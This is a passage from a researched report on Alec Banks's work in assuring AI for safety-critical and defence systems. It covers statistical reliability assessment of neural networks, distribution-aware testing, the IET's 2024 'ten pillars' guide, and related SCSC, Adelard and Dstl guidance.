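They also assessed CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The model's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This is useful evidence that the calculation works, but CORONET has only 11 inputs, far fewer than an image.

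### Limits and proposed remedies

The main practical obstacle is the number of inputs. Dividing each side of a square into 250 gives 62,500 cells, but doing the same in the eight dimensions of a compressed image gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. In the 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues therefore examined only the most frequently used cells. Dong and colleagues instead sampled k regions at random and took a weighted average of their error rates, λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ reflects how often region i occurs. This is still slow, because each CIFAR-10 region took 6.74 seconds, so the 25,000 regions in the later study would take about 47 hours if assessed one after another. The researchers used a sampling method designed for rare events and built the model so that engineers can replace that method with a faster one.

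The operational profile is hard to know before a system enters service. Developers often collect equal numbers of examples from every category, even when some are rare in practice. Dong and colleagues proposed adjusting the data with expert knowledge, records from similar products and simulation, then updating the profile during operation. Estimating how often inputs occur does not require labelling them, which makes this approach more feasible. The profile would still be difficult to estimate for a new military vehicle, whose future missions may have little in common with past ones.

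They acknowledged other assumptions. The minimum distance between labels comes from existing data, so engineers may have to recalculate it and redraw the cells as more data arrives. For regions where the network may be consistently wrong, they suggested better detection methods or paying people to label examples. The model also treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, although real changes, such as in lighting, may follow a pattern. The researchers treated the estimates for different cells as independent largely to keep the mathematics manageable, and this is not easy to justify.

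The model covers only classification. A vehicle must also locate an object, detect it in time and keep track of it, and Dong and colleagues left these functions to later work.

### Finding failures worth fixing

As well as estimating reliability, Banks and Cox worked with Wei Huang, Zhao and Xiaowei Huang on improving networks by finding mistakes that developers could correct through retraining. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued that many existing tests waste effort on inputs that a system would hardly ever meet, or on alterations that look unnatural.

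Their method starts from images that are typical of the data and close to the point where the network changes its answer. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most promising candidates and varies them, first looks for altered images that the network gets wrong, then tries to make the alterations less noticeable.

They tested the method on five image datasets. On MNIST, the network misclassified 67.6% of the images the method generated, compared with 42.2% for a standard attack starting from random images. When the standard attack used the new method's starting images, its success rate rose to 78.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing better starting images. The new method's images were much closer to the originals, scoring 0.042 against 0.696 on a measure where lower is better. But the new method took about 204 seconds, while the standard attack took a small fraction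 of a second.

These results cannot directly show how often a network fails, because the tests are designed to find weak spots. The researchers intended the two approaches to be used together in a cycle of assessing a network, finding its mistakes and retraining it.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has addressed some of the open problems in conservative Bayesian inference and found a new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes methods for testing the effect of wrongly assuming independence and for reusing evidence from before a software update. Salako and Muhammad themselves study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the records show that failures occurred but not which kind, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion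 even when trying to use the data conservatively, so taking the worst case over prior beliefs does not make up for poor records.

Other researchers have extended operational profiles to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a set number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks follow a stated profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a similar approach to several language-model agents working together. It divides tasks into groups, estimates each agent's failure probability in each group, and combines the results while allowing for uncertainty about how often each group occurs. This calculation resembles the earlier sum over cells, but the groups are much broader.

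Zhao also proposed rewording a request without changing the task, as a counterpart to making small changes to an image. The difficulties are greater than with images because a task may run over several turns of conversation and people may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. Zhao presented the proposal as a research plan and left validating the complete method to future work.

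## What part has Banks played in engineering institutions and guidance?

Banks's best-documented contribution to published guidance is to a 2024 IET guide to AI in safety-related systems, which lists Banks among 17 contributors. Banks also held a fellowship at York, spoke in an IET webinar series and interviewed Ashmore for the IET's blog. The Banks who contributed to similar guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club is a different person.

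### The York fellowship

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme ran from 2018 to 2023 with £12 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York. In *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the University of York reports 26 demonstration projects, 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained.

The programme invited people from industry, universities and regulators to apply for fellowships. These covered reasonable travel, accommodation and living expenses for a one-month residency at York, according to the University of York's *Programme Fellows*. Fellows therefore probably visited from their main jobs and received no salary for the fellowship. Simon Burton, a fellow from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, said that someone in that position would normally pay a university to do work for them. The fellowships instead let people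 from industry feel part of the York team.

Banks, Ashmore and Zhao were all fellows, but the University of York gives no dates for their fellowships. The clearest result of Banks's fellowship is the 2021 paper on reliability and safety arguments.

### The IET guide and its ten pillars

Banks is a fellow of the IET, a senior grade of membership. It is unclear what he spoke about in the webinar, because the IET announced a subject for only one of the three speakers, David Lindley of Volocopter, who covered the safety challenges of AI in aviation.

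The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) is much better documented. The IET's Engineering Safety Policy Panel formed a working group to write it. The contributors included engineers from Arup, IBM, Thales and Dyson, former nuclear and workplace-safety inspectors, and two people from Dstl, Banks and Julia Downes. Dstl funded the guide, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the Ministry of Defence's views.

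The working group wrote the guide for senior managers who are not AI specialists. It is organised around ten "pillars of assurance", subjects to consider when building a safety case for a system that uses AI.

| Pillar | Examples of what engineers should consider |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | How a wrong output could cause harm, and whether fixed rules can keep the system within safe limits |
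| Specification and architecture | What the user needs, whatever data happens to be available |
| Data | Whether the test data is independent of the training data, and whether inputs change over time |
| Machine learning | Whether the learning method suits the problem, and how to control learning during operation |
| Verification, validation and assurance | What analysis can add to test results |
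| Security | How an attacker could tamper with the training data, the sensors or the model |
| Algorithmic behaviour | How the algorithm's behaviour relates to what the system needs |
| Human factors | Whether an operator with little practice could take control in time |
| Maintenance and operation | Whether the system is still safe after a repair, an update or a change in its surroundings |
| Legal and ethical considerations | Who is responsible for behaviour that a product learns after its sale |

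The pillars may vary in importance between applications, and they can conflict. For example, the security chapter advises keeping a system's limitations confidential so that attackers cannot exploit them, but users need to know many of the same limitations to operate the system safely. The working group expected the safety case for the whole system to show how engineers had resolved such conflicts.

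### The gap in conventional safety arguments

The guide's main claim is that the usual way of showing that a system is safe doesn't fully cover AI. Engineers normally rely on recognised standards, such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. These standards recommend methods for software that people specify and write. Developers build AI with very different methods, so they can't show that it complies with conventional good practice and need other safety arguments.

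Part of the gap comes from requirements. The working group used the rule "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light" to show that even a simple requirement has exceptions, such as when the signal is broken or a police officer waves the driver through. Conventional software can also fail if engineers overlook an exception, but they can trace its behaviour to the incomplete requirement. With a learned system, engineers may struggle to identify the missing case or explain what the system did.

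Testing alone is unlikely to fill the gap. The working group cited permitted rates of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, depending on how critical the function is. To support the least demanding rate with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) of operation without a dangerous failure. The most demanding rate would require 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

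Conventional standards also require an impact assessment and fresh verification for every change to a safety-related system before it returns to service. A system that learns during operation cannot meet this requirement because it changes continually.

The working group described a three-step approach from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in January 2024:

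1. Apply the existing standards wherever possible, since much of a system that uses AI is conventional technology.
2. Where this is impossible, identify the safety principles behind the standards and argue that another method satisfies them equally well.
3. If this also fails, restrict the AI to areas that do not affect safety, for instance by enforcing fixed limits on its behaviour or having a person supervise it.

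The guide's example of the second step is Banks and Ashmore's 2019 paper on training data. The guide lists only eight of the paper's nine areas and does not explain why it omits verifiability, the area most relevant to the gap. The working group also cited the paper as an example of a standard to which data should conform. This is probably a mistake, because it is a position paper in which Banks and Ashmore ask for data to conform to standards.

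The chapter on algorithmic behaviour also resembles the 2019 paper. It advises engineers to understand what the system needs from the algorithm, relate this to how the algorithm works, and show that the result is appropriate. The first two steps correspond roughly to high-level and low-level requirements. The chapter repeats the paper's point that if engineers can specify the behaviour exactly, they should arguably use conventional software. Banks may well have influenced this chapter, but the guide does not attribute chapters to individuals.

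The third step is the most cautious. The IET's working group was more favourable to containing AI than Banks and Ashmore had been in 2019, and recommended a protective layer, often based on fixed rules, to act as a "safety jacket". Because 17 people contributed, this is only weak evidence that Banks had changed his position. Human supervision, the other option, may be less dependable than it sounds. The working group warned that people who oversee a largely autonomous system get little practice at controlling it and may not understand an unexpected situation quickly enough to prevent an accident.

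The guide is also unreliable on some technical points, and its intended readers may not notice. It attributes overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples, to too much data, but more data usually reduces the problem. One chapter calls for test data independent of the training data, but another allows developers to use test results to adjust the model, which would make those results a less trustworthy measure of how the model handles new data.

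### Banks's account of the guide

In Lenton's article, Banks explained that the guide was meant to highlight the risk of using AI in safety-related systems, not to examine AI technologies in detail or to provide a formal rule book or an approved method of developing software. The working group used recognised definitions where they existed, and tried to address "the fundamental differences between traditional and AI-based software" throughout the engineering process.

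Banks thought it important that the volunteers came from across industry and government, because this brought a broad range of perspectives and "avoided fixation on any specific sector needs". But such a general guide cannot specify how reliable a particular component must be or what evidence a particular regulator will accept. The working group acknowledged that there was still no generally agreed process for assuring the safety of AI, and that following the guide might not be enough to comply with the law. A manager could use the guide to decide what to ask an engineering team, but would need more specific standards to judge the answers.

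### The conversation about the Future Combat Air System

To support the working group's paper, Banks interviewed Ashmore about the Future Combat Air System, and the IET published the exchange on its blog. Banks first asked why AI was so desirable "and perhaps even inevitable" for such programmes. Ashmore replied that its use was inevitable. He said that much of the system's effectiveness, in the air and on the ground, would come from software, and that appropriate use of AI could help engineers produce better software faster. He expected the first uses to be drawing insights from large volumes of data and optimising over large problem spaces. He also thought engineers would use AI throughout the system's life, including during design.

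Banks then raised AI's unpredictable behaviour and sometimes opaque design, and added, "We still have to provide current levels of technical assurance". This is the closest Banks came in the conversation to stating a position, and it implies that the difficulty of assuring AI does not justify weaker assurance. Ashmore's recommendation of a robust architecture fits the guide's advice on protective layers.

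Finally, Banks asked whether businesses, engineers and regulators were preparing for what they would need to stay competitive. Ashmore saw widespread awareness but uneven progress. Unresolved questions included how to use the terabytes of data that each flight could generate, and how to train engineers and operators to work with AI. Ashmore cited "the standards and guidance work you've been involved in" as an example of good progress. The guidance is presumably the IET guide, but Ashmore did not name any standards, and Banks's public profiles list none.

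### The Safety-Critical Systems Club

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a professional network for people who develop, study or regulate systems whose failure could cause serious harm. Its working group on autonomous systems publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. In the third edition, SCSC (2022) set objectives at three levels. In a self-driving car, the lowest level is a single computation, such as planning a route, where engineers mainly try to prevent faults. The middle level is the architecture around that computation, which helps the car tolerate faults, for example by checking the sensors and whether the planned route makes sense. The highest level is the whole car and what it should and should not do on the road.

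Under the guidance, developers should provide evidence that they have met each objective. One objective is that the system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training. The guidance suggests methods, but developers can choose others. By 2022 engineers had applied the objectives in several projects, though the working group did not yet consider them proven through use.

Ashmore contributed to this guidance, but the 2022 list of contributors includes Andrew Banks of LDRA, not Alec Banks. Andrew Banks also co-wrote the earlier editions (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019; Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020). The two are easy to confuse because both wrote with Ashmore at about the same time. *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, by Andrew Banks, Alexander and Ashmore (2018), introduced the club's working group a year before Alec Banks and Ashmore published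 their paper on training data. The 2022 guidance also cites a 2017 paper on assured reinforcement learning by Mason, Calinescu, Kudenko and "A. Banks", an initial that fits either person.

The SCSC publication index, with entries up to May 2026, lists nothing under Alec Banks's name. It does include papers that Ashmore wrote with James Sharp, another of Banks's co-authors at Dstl. The SCSC warns that its records are patchy before 2013, but this matters little here because Banks's work on assurance came later. A greater limitation is that the index credits much of the club's guidance, including *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), to working groups without naming their members. Banks could therefore have contributed to that edition without being listed.

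### The Adelard safety-case templates

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report from the safety consultancy Adelard, is closer to a practical example of the alternative arguments that the IET's working group wanted. It provides outline arguments that engineers can adapt to their own projects. These cover developing safety requirements, analysing hazards, monitoring a system that contains machine learning, assuring a learned sensor, and managing changes to the system.

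The report also has templates for "argument defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. If engineers claim that a sensor reliably detects pedestrians, a defeater might be that nobody has tested it at night. The engineers would then have to provide the missing evidence or limit the claim to daylight. Adelard had released an interim version to get feedback. The report names Banks only as a recipient, which is not evidence of authorship. Banks may have commissioned it, commented on it or just read it.

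### Guidance from Dstl and the Ministry of Defence

Dstl's 2021 booklet on assurance is one of its "Biscuit Books", short introductions to read over tea and a biscuit. Dstl distinguished confidence based on how developers built a system from confidence based on testing the result, and said a safety case generally needs both. It also advised engineers to try to make the system misbehave, because those who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. More assurance is needed when failure would be serious or when thousands of copies will operate for years. The booklet's account of data resembles Banks and Ashmore's but is more cautious, stating that training data "partially expresses requirements" because the algorithm learns only an approximate relationship between inputs and outputs. Banks or Ashmore could have contributed this idea, but Dstl credits the booklet to the laboratory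 as a whole, and no public source names Banks as an author.

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which directs defence teams on how to put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. None of Banks's public profiles mentions JSP 936 or a part in writing the ministry's AI policy in 2025 or 2026. His work on the IET guide is not evidence of a role in JSP 936 either, because the guide's disclaimer says readers should not assume that it reflects current or future ministry policy.
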